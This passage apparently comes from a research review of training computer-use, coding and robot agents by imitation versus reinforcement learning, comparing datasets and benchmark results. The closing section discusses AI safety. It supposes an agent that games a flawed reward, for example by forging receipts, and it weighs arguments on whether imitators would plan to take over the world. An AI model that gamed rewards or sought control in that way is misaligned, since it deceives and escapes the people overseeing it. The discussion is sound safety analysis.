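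Adding recordings had brought little improvement when the data contained only screens and actions. With the full training method, success rose from 9.8% with 7,000 trajectories to 18.5% with 27,000, even though most of the added recordings came from Windows and macOS and OSWorld mainly tests Ubuntu. The earlier limit therefore didn't come from the people in the recordings, since agents trained on their clicks scored much higher once the data included reasons. However, a stronger AI model wrote those reasons after seeing a red marker where the person had clicked, so the resulting agent copies both people's actions and an AI model's explanations of them.

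The largest version, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0%, with help from 8,000 trajectories from another AI agent. People scored about 72% in the original OSWorld test. If the people who recorded AgentNet would score the same, the copying gap is about 27 points. This estimate is rough because different people recorded AgentNet and took the original test, and because Wang and colleagues used a repaired version of the benchmark.

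### The same recordings made another agent worse

*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets for fine-tuning UI-TARS 7B, ByteDance's open computer-use model, which initially scored 26.3% on OSWorld. After one epoch (a single pass through the data) on AgentNet, its score fell to 8–10%. One epoch on the researchers' own synthetic dataset, ProCUA-SFT, instead raised the original model's score to 45.0%.

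An AI model, Kimi-K2.5, produced that dataset without human demonstrators. It looks at a desktop, proposes a task, and lists the conditions the task depends on, such as that a file called Q3.xlsx exists. For part of the data, the same model then checks each condition under a separate prompt and proposes another task if one fails. It then carries out the task, writing down its reasoning at each step. Many of the desktops contain real spreadsheets and presentations, so the tasks can involve complicated documents.

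Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's poor result on its narrow tasks, its lack of complex work across several applications, and the human mistakes and wasted steps in its recordings. These causes are plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

| | AgentNet | ProCUA-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 634 people | one AI model |
| Trajectories | 22,500 | 93,000 |
| Average steps per trajectory | 18.6 | 29.7 |
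| Clicks as a share of actions | 63% | 41% |
| Training updates in one epoch | 750 | about 4,800 |
| OSWorld score after training | 8–10% | 45.0% |

The number of updates can't explain the whole difference. Jung and colleagues also trained UI-TARS for about 700 updates on each of four selections of ProCUA trajectories, and it scored between 24.9% and 30.9%, about 15 to 20 points higher than after a similar amount of training on AgentNet.

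Trajectory length may matter less than the averages suggest. The median is 17 steps for AgentNet and about 19 for ProCUA, so typical trajectories are similar in length, and the difference in averages comes mostly from a minority of very long ones. These could still be valuable, because they contain the kind of work agents tend to fail at.

The explanation about cross-application work is weaker than it looks. Of the ProCUA trajectories that Jung and colleagues analysed, 73.9% use a single application and 26.1% use more than one. Wang and colleagues classify 30.6% of AgentNet tasks as needing more than one application or website, which is a similar share, even if the definitions differ. Variety did help in the one controlled test, where choosing ProCUA trajectories to cover as many combinations of applications as possible gave a score of 30.9%, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary selection.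 That gain of 3.6 points is useful but small compared with the difference between the datasets.

ProCUA also resembles OSWorld more closely than AgentNet does. Nearly half of its labelled trajectories use LibreOffice, an office suite that features heavily in OSWorld, and some of its starting desktops come from setup files that ship with OSWorld. Most of AgentNet's recordings are from Windows and macOS, and Wang and colleagues made sure that its tasks didn't overlap with OSWorld's. An agent can benefit from practising in the test's environment even if it has never seen the test's tasks.

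The share of clicks points to a different kind of human habit. Clicking is easy and reliable for a person with a mouse, so the demonstration is sound, but copying it is riskier for an agent that sometimes misjudges coordinates. A click has to land on the right pixels, while a keyboard shortcut works wherever the button is. Jung and colleagues suggest that ProCUA's greater use of the keyboard helped for this reason, but they did not test its effect separately.

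Jung and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's layout from that of the people's behaviour. Each ProCUA sample has exactly the layout that the agent sees when it acts, with the three latest screenshots and a written summary of earlier steps. Training an agent on a different layout would create a distribution shift of its own, which could harm the agent even if every recorded click were perfect.

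It also doesn't isolate the effect of noise, and ProCUA contains noise too. In a sample of its trajectories, about 64% returned at least once to a screen they had already visited. Some of those returns are necessary, as when a task involves copying figures from several documents, but others follow an error. The pipeline also relies on the model's own report of success, with no outside check. To measure the effect of noise, researchers would have to train the same agent on AgentNet twice, with and without the faulty steps, and keep everything else the same.

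### How both results can be true

Wang and colleagues reported large gains from recordings that Jung and colleagues found harmful. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how well the agents performed before training on them. Wang and colleagues began with general vision-language models, and the ones behind their two largest agents scored only 4–5% on OSWorld. The 10% score that was a steep drop for UI-TARS would have been an improvement for those models.

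OpenCUA-7B, the version closest in size to UI-TARS, scored about 27%, roughly the score UI-TARS had before Jung and colleagues retrained it. Its training involved far more than one pass through AgentNet. Wang and colleagues used about 38,000 trajectories, many of them unreleased, and mixed them with general text and image data and exercises in locating items on a screen. Human trajectories made up only about a fifth of the training mixture. The general data can help a model keep abilities that training on trajectories alone might overwrite.

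Training on either dataset seems to have overwritten some of UI-TARS's existing skills. Early in training on ProCUA, its score fell to 11.7%, less than half its previous score. It recovered within about 700 updates and kept improving, while the agent trained on AgentNet never recovered. One explanation is that learning any new style of output disrupted the existing skills, and only ProCUA taught UI-TARS enough to replace them. In that case, the failure to recover is better evidence about the quality of human demonstrations than the initial drop.

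The low scores are also hard to interpret because OSWorld contains impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring failure. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) counts 30 of these, so an agent that gave up on every task would score 8%. In the paper's tests, an untrained model passed 86.7% of the impossible tasks but only 4.4% of the others. A score of 8–10% could therefore come from an agent with almost no useful skill, or from one that has kept some skill but no longer gives up when it should.

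The two studies suggest that raw human recordings are poor training data for these agents but become much better with careful processing. Neither study shows that people's mistakes are the main reason the raw recordings are poor. A direct test would be to retrain UI-TARS on AgentNet with OpenCUA's reasoning and data mixture.

### Ten possible actions instead of one

A recording shows one action at each screen, although several might be equally good. If a clerk saves a file from the "File" menu, the loss penalises a model for preferring the keyboard shortcut. Thousands of recordings of similar screens would include both methods, but a model trained on only a few may learn to treat one person's choice as the only correct action.

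He and colleagues tried to correct this with a small dataset of 312 Windows tasks, which two people recorded in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the missing reasoning for every recorded step and proposed nine other actions, each with its own reasoning. Nobody carried out these alternatives, so the history in each training example still follows the person's route and only the next action differs.

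They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on this data and tested it on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories with nine alternatives at each step | 36.0% |

Adding the alternatives raised success by almost 19 points over training on the human recordings alone. The improvement could come from the variety of actions, from Claude's skill, or simply from having more examples. The enriched dataset is ten times as large, and nine tenths of its actions come from Claude, which scores 32.6% on the same test. He et al. found that the trained agent had mainly become better at planning and at checking its own work, which suggests that it learned from Claude's reasoning as well as from the range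 of actions.

The comparison with Claude's own trajectories is more informative, because it keeps the teacher and the number of trajectories the same. The agent scored about 10 points higher when Claude's advice started from screens that a person had reached. When Claude works alone, an early mistake can lead it to useless screens, which the agent then learns from too. A person who knows the task steers the recording away from such screens. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't show the agent how to recover from its own errors, but it avoids training the agent on Claude's errors.

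To isolate the effect of showing only one path, He and colleagues would have needed to train a version on ten examples per step, all recommending the person's action but each with different reasoning written by Claude. If that version scored much less than 36%, the variety of actions would explain the difference.

The agent also scored higher than Claude, its main teacher, but the lead of 3.4 points is only about five tasks. It also shows signs of overfitting to short recordings. Over 90% of the human recordings had fewer than 15 steps, and when He and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 30 steps to 50, success fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, because the agent often failed to detect that it had finished and undid its work. But the original model's score also fell, from 14.9% to 11.9%, so the recordings can't be the only cause.

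### Copied detours

Removing wrong steps can still leave detours. On the 12-step route through the menus to open a form, every click is correct and needed for that route. A reflector that examines one step at a time may therefore keep them all, even if using the search box would have taken 7 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient methods, such as keyboard shortcuts or short scripts.

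*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an agent copying such a detour. The benchmark has 300 tasks in Salesforce, a system that companies use to manage customer records. Without a demonstration, one agent opened the "Reports" page with a single click on its tab. After receiving a human demonstration, it reached the same page by opening a menu called the App Launcher, typing "Reports" and clicking on the result. The annotator had used this longer route in the demonstration after learning it from a Salesforce tutorial.

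The agent copied this route from its prompt, not from training. GPT-5 had summarised the human recordings as short plans, which the agent read before starting. The agent could still take the shortcut and had done so before, so the demonstration changed only its choice of route. SFT should make such a habit harder to avoid because it changes the policy itself, but this example doesn't test that.

The demonstrations raised the success rate of every agent that Dai and colleagues tested, and most agents also needed fewer steps. The success rate of OpenAI's computer-use agent rose from 16% to 29%, while its average fell from 31 steps to 27. Among the stronger agents, only Gemini 2.5 Pro took more steps. Its average rose from 15.6 to 19.5, while its success rate rose from 31% to 46%. Copied detours account for some of the extra steps. But Dai and colleagues also found that agents without a demonstration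 sometimes stopped too early, so some of the increase came from finishing tasks. They did not count how many steps each cause added.

Better evidence that training transmits detours comes from software repair, where the teachers were AI models. Developers usually train agents on every step of successful attempts to fix a bug. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found that 7–9% of file views in such attempts showed only material the teacher had already viewed. Between 7.6% and 9.3% of the attempts passed the tests but used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally.

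The paper's method, P2T, starts with the fix that a human developer wrote. AI models use it to work out which facts an agent would need to discover and in what order. The teacher then solves the bug without seeing the fix, a few steps at a time. At each point, the method compares several continuations, discards those that don't uncover enough of the necessary facts, and keeps the shortest of the rest. P2T can therefore replace a long route with a shorter one, which a filter on single steps can't do.

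On a standard test of 500 bugs, the results for a student with 32 billion parameters were as follows.

| Training trajectories | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of attempts that passed the tests | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| The same, without the steps that caused tool errors | 40.6% | $0.95 |
| P2T, same number of trajectories | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| P2T, all trajectories | 50.4% | $0.78 |

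The masking in the second row, which resembles OpenCUA's, gained only 1 point. It left the trajectories the same length and made the student's runs no cheaper. Masking never produced a larger gain with the other students, teachers and tests.

Most of P2T's 10.8-point gain came from bugs where the ordinary method had found no successful attempt to learn from, rather than from avoiding detours. When the number of trajectories was the same, the gain was 2.8 points. A separate comparison isolated the preference for short routes by choosing at random among equally informative continuations instead of taking the shortest. This made the training trajectories 7% longer and reduced the share of bugs fixed from 50.4% to 48.8%. Detours in the data therefore seem to reduce success modestly in this setting.

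Their effect on efficiency is easier to see. In a comparison with a second teacher, P2T's training trajectories were 9% shorter than the ordinary ones and had 31% less repeated viewing. The student trained on them also had 10% shorter runs and 20% less repeated viewing, although nothing shortened its runs during the test. This is consistent with cloning passing on detours roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

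P2T also checks for reasoning written with hindsight, rejecting any inserted step that refers to a file the agent couldn't yet have known about or draws a conclusion it couldn't yet have reached. Without this check, the share of bugs fixed fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, because the student learned to make the same unjustified leaps. OpenCUA's generator could cause a similar problem when it explains a click that depended on something only the person knew.

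Computer-use developers report related problems with trajectories that their models generate. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports that agents trained on successful attempts became fragile unless the developers aggressively removed inefficient steps. The fragile agents gave conflicting actions for the same screen or clicked the same spot endlessly. Filtering can also matter without training. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025), an agent consulted relevant parts of tutorial videos during a task, and it did worse when the researchers stopped filtering the actions they had extracted from the videos.

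An agent that copies a mix of habits can be inconsistent as well as slow. When asked to reopen a closed browser tab, one of Wang and colleagues' agents sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many more steps and gives it more chances to fail. Its results varied even with greedy decoding. In tests that differed only in small details such as the date, the agent completed about 20% of OSWorld's tasks on a single attempt, but about 39% at least once in sixteen attempts. It therefore succeeded only some of the time on nearly half of the tasks it could do.

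### Slower than the people they learned from

In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 113 difficult tasks. The agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as people who knew the software and had practised the tasks. This suggests that copied detours are not the main cause of the agents' inefficiency, because agents slowed mainly by copied detours should take about as long as the people they copied.

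The table shows average times for long tasks in the image editor GIMP, long tasks in LibreOffice, and tasks in the data-visualisation program Tableau. Success rates are in brackets.

| | GIMP | LibreOffice | Tableau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised people | 18 s | 25 s | 16 s |
| OpenCUA-7B | 169 s (0%) | 193 s (0%) | 216 s (2%) |
| Agent-S3 with GPT-5 | 998 s (6%) | 1,231 s (8%) | 623 s (3%) |

These times include failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they largely measure how long an agent keeps going before it fails. A practised person can finish most of the tasks in fewer than 10 steps, while the agents could use up to 30. On those tasks, an agent that gets stuck and uses all 30 takes more than three times as many steps as the person, and it also needs time to compute each one.

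Liu and colleagues identify two main causes of the delay. Agents usually make a new plan after every change on the screen, and they keep trying difficult steps until they run out of attempts. The agents could not have copied either behavior from the clicks in a recording. OpenCUA's action reduction had removed most of the people's pauses, so the time an agent spends at each screen comes from its own computation. OpenCUA's training may even encourage this computation, since it teaches the agent to write out its reasoning before every action.

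Extra steps are more likely to be copied from human demonstrations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *OSWorld-Human*, in which agents took about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on OSWorld's easier tasks. Agents may have learned some of these extra steps from ordinary annotators, who probably take longer routes than practised experts. But an agent that copied its annotators faithfully would take about as many steps as they do, so any steps beyond that belong to the copying gap. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare how many steps AgentNet's annotators and the agents trained on their recordings take on the same tasks.

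Liu and colleagues partly blame gaps in human demonstrations. They argue that training on recordings from about a hundred programs doesn't teach an agent the specific procedures of any one of them, so it has to work out each task step by step. Their own agent first explores a program without human help and stores the procedures that work. In tests, it completed about 25–37% of the long tasks and the tasks in unfamiliar programs, in 27 to 44 seconds on average. The agent also records which operations it failed at during exploration, and gives up immediately when a task needs one of them. This simpler change accounted for most of the time saved. Without it, the agent took 84 seconds on the GIMP tasks instead of 32.

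## Before-and-after studies: what changes when agents also learn from their own attempts

To look for the cause of an imitation plateau, researchers can add one thing to an agent's training and measure its score again. Sohm and colleagues found that their Klask clones' play barely changed with sixty times the data. They expect that adding a method aimed at distribution shift, such as a variant of DAgger, could raise the clones to their demonstrator's level.

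A teacher's corrections address distribution shift, and so they target the copying gap, which is the gap between the agent's score and its teacher's. The test is whether they raise the agent's score more than ordinary demonstrations would. Rewards can narrow either this gap or the one between the teacher and the best possible performance, so a gain from rewards doesn't show which gap shrank unless the teacher's score is also known. An agent that improves from 45% to 60% while its teacher scores 70% may only have learned to copy the teacher better.

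### Corrections from a teacher

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on agents that fix software bugs, in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. Their method works as follows:

1. The student model starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn, up to the 30th, a stronger model takes over and finishes the job. Nobody tells it that another model did the earlier work.
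3. The researchers keep the attempt only if the repaired code passes its tests.
4. They fine-tune the student on the stronger model's part of the attempt.

In DAgger, the teacher supplies one action at a time. If the teacher instead finishes the task, DAgger's guarantee no longer holds, but the tests can check the result.

The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, had already learned from 2,000 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could fix 31.2% of 500 bugs. Further training on 961 corrected attempts and 961 ordinary ones by Claude raised this to 39.0%. Training on 2,000 ordinary attempts instead raised it to 34.4%, and 3,000 raised it to 36.0%. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons, because every run started from the same model and the first two used nearly the same number of attempts. A smaller student showed the same pattern.

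Lauffer and colleagues also measured the distribution shift. They converted each attempt's history into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the students' histories with Claude's at each turn. The difference rose sharply between about the 10th and 30th turns and then kept growing, although the students had been trained to imitate Claude. Some of this difference may be harmless, since histories that differ in wording or approach can still lead to a fix.

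Some attempts passed the tests but weren't worth copying because they contained loops, in which a model repeated one action or read files over and over. The researchers removed any attempt with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This filter removed only 3.6% of the attempts for the larger student and 8.5% for the smaller one. Without it, the larger student fixed 36.4% of bugs instead of 40.0% (its best score, reached with extra ordinary attempts). The smaller one, tested on a different set of bugs, fixed 11% instead of 17%, which was worse than its 13.3% before the training. Even with the filter, the larger student still looped after the training. Loops occurred in 54% of the failures in which it never submitted a fix, compared with 58% before the training.

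A correction from a person might not have the same effect, because people and agents make different mistakes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had computer-use agents take over tasks after a mistake and try to finish them. OpenCUA-32B, which learned largely from human recordings, succeeded 37.2% of the time when it took over one step after the mistake and 25.9% when it took over five steps after. Most mistakes in human recordings are slips that show up immediately, such as a click in the wrong place. Agents more often make planning errors that become visible only several steps later.

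The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data, with 100,000 recorded steps in each.

| Training data | Success on OSWorld | Success after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without recoveries | 15.3% | 10.4% |
| Human steps, with 10% human recoveries | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Human steps, with 10% recoveries from agents' mistakes | 18.8% | 19.5% |
| Agents' steps, with 10% recoveries from agents' mistakes | 21.4% | 22.1% |

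Only a tenth of the data differs between the second and third rows, yet success after a mistake rises by 8 points. This supports the idea that agents need to see recoveries from the kinds of mistakes they make. But the new recoveries may also have been better written, because an AI model produced them with hints from other attempts at the same task, so the comparison doesn't test that idea alone. The mistakes came from three other agents rather than the one in training. More recoveries didn't always help. When they made up 30% of an all-agent mixture, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, below the result with none.

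The last two rows can also be compared with the ProCUA study, in which human recordings harmed an agent and synthetic ones helped it. The two rows use equal amounts of data, and replacing the remaining human steps with agents' steps adds 2.6 points, far less than the difference Jung and colleagues found.

Some developers combine corrections with RL. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose developers let a teacher model take over when the agent's steps keep scoring badly. They then train the agent with two stages of RL, so we can't tell from its final score of 78.9% on the AndroidWorld benchmark how much the takeovers contributed.

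### Experience without a reward

Many tasks have no reliable reward. A website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), from researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, offers a way to learn from experience in such cases. The agent returns to situations in the expert's demonstrations, tries some other actions, and records what happens. Nobody scores the results. The researchers use them in two ways:

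- In implicit world modelling, the policy network learns to predict the situation that follows each action, and then learns from the demonstrations as usual.
- In self-reflection, a language model compares the results of the expert's action with those of the alternatives and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. The agent learns to produce the explanation and then the expert's action.

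For example, an agent might try to submit an expense claim without its receipt and get an error message. The demonstrations alone would show that clerks attach receipts but not what happens if they don't.

In eight test environments, these methods beat plain imitation by nearly 10 percentage points on average. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to outperform plain imitation trained on all of them. That comparison leaves out the many interactions the agents also collected themselves. RL also reached higher scores when it started from agents trained with these methods.

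The gain probably comes from copying the expert more closely, because training still treats the expert's action as correct at every step. Self-reflection could even strengthen a detour. If a clerk opens a form through the menus and the agent tries the faster search box, the language model still has to explain why the menus were better.

### Robots that practise

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used practice to improve a robot policy that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The policy in *π∗0.6* is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Their method, RECAP, has four steps:

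1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure and can take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. That prediction is used to label each recorded action as good or bad, depending on whether it brought success closer than expected.
4. The policy learns from all the data with this label as an extra input. When the robot works, it receives the "good" label.

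Suppose the second network expects 40 more steps. If it expects 30 after the next ten, the robot has made ordinary progress. If it expects 20, those ten steps saved ten others. Written as a formula, with a cost of 1 per step,

advantage = −10 + (−20) − (−40) = +10

A detour can therefore get a bad label even in an attempt that succeeds, which plain cloning can't do.

On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. If a robot's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, its failures halve, but its throughput rises by only an eighth at the same speed. Doubling throughput would also require each attempt to take about 44% less time. If both figures apply to the same task, the robot therefore became considerably faster as well as more reliable.

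We can't tell how much of these gains came from rewards and how much from corrections, since RECAP uses both. The gains are also measured against earlier versions of the robot rather than its human operators, so we can't tell whether it overcame the demonstrator gap.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RECAP without human corrections in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*. Starting from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, they got an average success rate of 68.0% on five tasks, compared with 62.7% for fine-tuning on demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that corrections produced much of the improvement in the original study, because the base model and tasks were different and the researchers were testing RECAP as a rival to their own method. All their percentages are consistent with 75 attempts per policy. If so, RECAP succeeded only four more times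 than fine-tuning did.

Chen and colleagues' own method reached 88.0% from the same starting point. When an attempt fails, a learned model predicts the results of several possible corrections, and the most promising one becomes training data. The method achieved a large gain without human corrections, although corrections of some kind still seem to have mattered.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gives the clearest case of a robot dropping a detour. They recorded a single, non-optimal 99-step demonstration of a robot arm inserting a plug, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. The first version of the policy to succeed in all 50 tests took 54 steps.

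Training used a discount factor of 0.97, so a success after n steps was worth 0.97ⁿ at the start of the attempt. A success after 54 steps was worth about 0.19, roughly four times the 0.05 for one after 99 steps. This gave the agent a strong incentive to be quick, even though there was no direct reward for speed.

The demonstration was still useful. During training, the system moved the arm back towards the demonstrated path whenever it strayed more than 2 cm. These corrections stopped once the arm could succeed with fewer than ten of them. An RL method that started with 20 demonstrations but lacked this guidance never inserted the plug after the same eight minutes of training. On a drawer-opening task, however, keeping the guidance on throughout training made performance peak and then decline.

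Liu and colleagues compared step counts for only one task and one attempt by the policy. Step counts alone also don't show whether the arm took a straighter path or made larger movements. A policy cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded in only 2 of 50 tests on the plug task, so its copying gap was a much bigger problem than the length of its route.

Agents that practice don't always outperform their demonstrator. Tony H. (2026) studied cooperating teams in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent gets one suggested action from its clone and one from a policy trained by RL, and a set of value networks chooses the team's combination of actions. The teams outperformed their clones on all four benchmarks but outperformed the demonstrator on only two.

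### Computer-use agents before and after practice

Three computer-use projects from 2026 report how much their agents gained after an imitation stage: *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues), *CUA-Master* and *EvoCUA*. In all three, most or all of the demonstrations for that stage came from AI models.

| Agent and test | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| CUA-Lite, office tasks on a desktop | 32.8% | 38.6% |
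| CUA-Lite, web browser | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| CUA-Lite, phone (with partial credit) | 34.6% | 46.7% |
| CUA-Master, OSWorld 2.0 | about 22% | 36.9% |
| CUA-Master, Agents' Last Exam | about 10% | 25.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B, OSWorld | about 48.5% | 56.7% |

The "about" figures come from subtracting the reported gains from the final scores.

CUA-Lite has the most informative baseline because the teacher, GPT-5.5, was evaluated on some of the same tasks. On 332 desktop tasks, the student initially scored 27.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Fine-tuning on GPT-5.5's successful attempts raised its score to 44.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 67.9%, about 23 points higher. The student has only 4 billion parameters, so it may be unable to represent its teacher's policy. With a gap that large, RL could improve the student a lot without taking it past GPT-5.5. On browser tasks, the student scored 72.8% after RL, still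 below the 78.4% that GPT-5.5 scored on a larger set of similar tasks.

The RL method in CUA-Lite, called GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets the weight

(its reward − the group's average) / (the group's standard deviation)

If an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing from that task. This may help explain why RL added nothing when Zhou and colleagues first tried it on desktop tasks from the same collection as the demonstrations. They suspect that imitation had already taught the agent what it could learn from those tasks. RL began to help when they switched to a different set of tasks.

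The study ran RL five times on each platform with different random seeds, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. But it did not give another copy of the student the same amount of extra training on demonstrations. The results therefore show that practice helped, but we can't tell whether it helped more than further imitation would have.

*CUA-Master* uses "capability plateau" to mean that gains from SFT were levelling off as its developers added data, which doesn't indicate the demonstrator's level. The developers wanted RL to break through this plateau. They had fine-tuned the agent in three rounds, on a collection that grew to about 115,000 tasks, and improvement on the simpler tests had nearly stopped. RL on about 12,000 tasks then added roughly 15 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks. The developers chose those tasks for their quality and sampled eight attempts at each. A fair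 test of the reward would fine-tune a second copy of the agent on successful attempts at the same tasks, with the same computing budget.

EvoCUA's developers break its improvement down further. The 32-billion-parameter agent gained 15.7 points over its base model:

- 4.8 points came from giving it more actions, such as a triple click and the ability to hold down a key.
- 2.6 came from a short imitation stage on about 1,000 trajectories.
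- 3.1 came from fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, with redundant steps removed.
- 3.2 came from comparing failed attempts with successful ones and training the agent to prefer the better action at the point where they diverged.
- 1.9 came from repeating the last two stages.

The first item matters for diagnosis because an agent that can't hold down Shift may stay stuck on a spreadsheet task whatever demonstrations or rewards it gets. The fourth combines learning from the agent's own attempts with training it to stop and reconsider after a mistake. Just over half of the total gain came from the agent's own attempts.

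EvoCUA also applied its method to OpenCUA-72B, which had learned mainly from human recordings of computer use. An early version of the experiment added no new demonstrations and only fine-tuned the agent on its own successful attempts at synthetic tasks. Its score rose above the original by 2.6 points with 20,000 samples, 6.8 after a second round with 226,000, and 8.1 with a million. This is direct evidence that an agent trained on people's recordings can improve by learning from its own successes. It doesn't show that the human demonstrators had been limiting the agent, because such an agent still had a large copying gap, and EvoCUA did not test the effect of adding a million human samples instead.

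They also found that the initial imitation stage should be light, because heavy imitation often produced better scores at first but left an agent that was harder to improve through practice.

### Whether practice generalises better than copying

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that the two methods teach different things. In one experiment, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the instructions explained this. In another experiment, a model was trained to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

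The researchers gave a language model some initial SFT, and continued from that point with either more SFT or RL.

| Test with changed rules | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Both methods started from the same model and were compared by the amount of computation used, but their training content differed. SFT repeated fixed solutions under a rule that never changed, so the model could ignore the sentence stating the rule, much as a driving agent can ignore the pedestrian and watch the brake light.

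*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Varying the training instructions made SFT much better at handling new rules, and adding written reasoning to the demonstrations improved its results on harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL, so much of the original failure came from narrow demonstrations rather than from imitation itself.

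*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that performance under changed rules peaked early in SFT and then fell. RL mostly restored the lost performance, but couldn't do so fully when SFT had gone too far. This fits EvoCUA's results with heavy imitation. It also means the measured benefit of RL depends on when researchers stop SFT.

DeepSeek had another reason to avoid imitation when developing its 2025 reasoning model, R1. It suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored, so it trained a first version, R1-Zero, by RL without any examples of reasoning, rewarding correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

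R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without first being fine-tuned on human reasoning. It doesn't test whether such fine-tuning would have held the model back, because the developers did not train a matching model on human solutions and then apply the same RL. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of human mathematics before RL began. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers started the final R1's training with SFT on a few thousand curated examples.

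In the same project, however, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the exam, while a model of the same size trained by large-scale RL scored 47.0%. Copying a much stronger teacher can work better than practising alone, though the model may still perform worse than its teacher.

### When demonstrations have to come first

RL can reinforce successful attempts only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one success. If imitation raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%. An imitation-trained agent that fails most of the time can therefore still be a good starting point for RL, as it was for the Minecraft and StarCraft agents.

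*Habitat-Web*, by Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022), shows that reinforcement learning (RL) can fail when agents don't start by imitating demonstrations. People steered virtual robots through simulated homes from a web browser. In one task, the robot had to find an object, pick it up, find a certain piece of furniture and put the object there. Agents that imitated 9,500 human demonstrations succeeded about 18% of the time when the objects were in new places, while agents trained only with RL stayed at 0%.

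In a simpler task that required only finding an object, agents trained to imitate 70,000 human demonstrations did better than agents trained with RL on 240,000 trajectories they had collected themselves. The imitating agents had picked up human search habits, such as peeking into rooms and checking corners.

This comparison did not match the two methods on data or computation, and a reward for each stage of the task might have helped RL. Still, it is strong evidence that imitation can succeed where a standard RL method fails completely. *Physical AI* notes a similar result for recorded human demonstrations and recommends that, when imitation fails, researchers check the data, the training choices and distribution shift before blaming supervised learning.

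A follow-up by Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, *PIRLNav* (2023), added RL after imitation and reached a 65.0% success rate at finding objects. It also compared human demonstrations with shortest routes computed by a program that knew where the object was. RL worked better after imitating people than after imitating shortest routes, even when both imitation-trained agents started with the same success rate on the training tasks. The shortest routes contained no searching, so they taught the agent little about how to look for an object whose location it didn't know. The agent can learn this from a person's wandering path, even if the path may be a detour to anyone who knows where the object is.

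## The argument that copying people is safer, and its critics

Some AI safety researchers see the imitation plateau as an advantage. An agent trained on a flawed reward may learn to forge receipts, but an agent trained only to copy honest clerks never receives a reward, so nothing in its training favours forgery.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the simplest agent of this kind, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an agent wouldn't plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thinks some obvious objections are manageable. The user can work the machine by remote control, so both have the same actions available, and can get help from another AI on tasks too hard for a person alone. He still concludes that the approach is seriously flawed, because a machine often can't do what the person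 does.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An agent that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so they don't expect an advanced imitator to do so. They contrast this with RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than human-like.

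This argument depends on the agent's behavior staying close to a person's in situations that no recording covers. A million copies of one clerk working at high speed would be in a position no person has ever been in, so the recordings can't show what a person would do there.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

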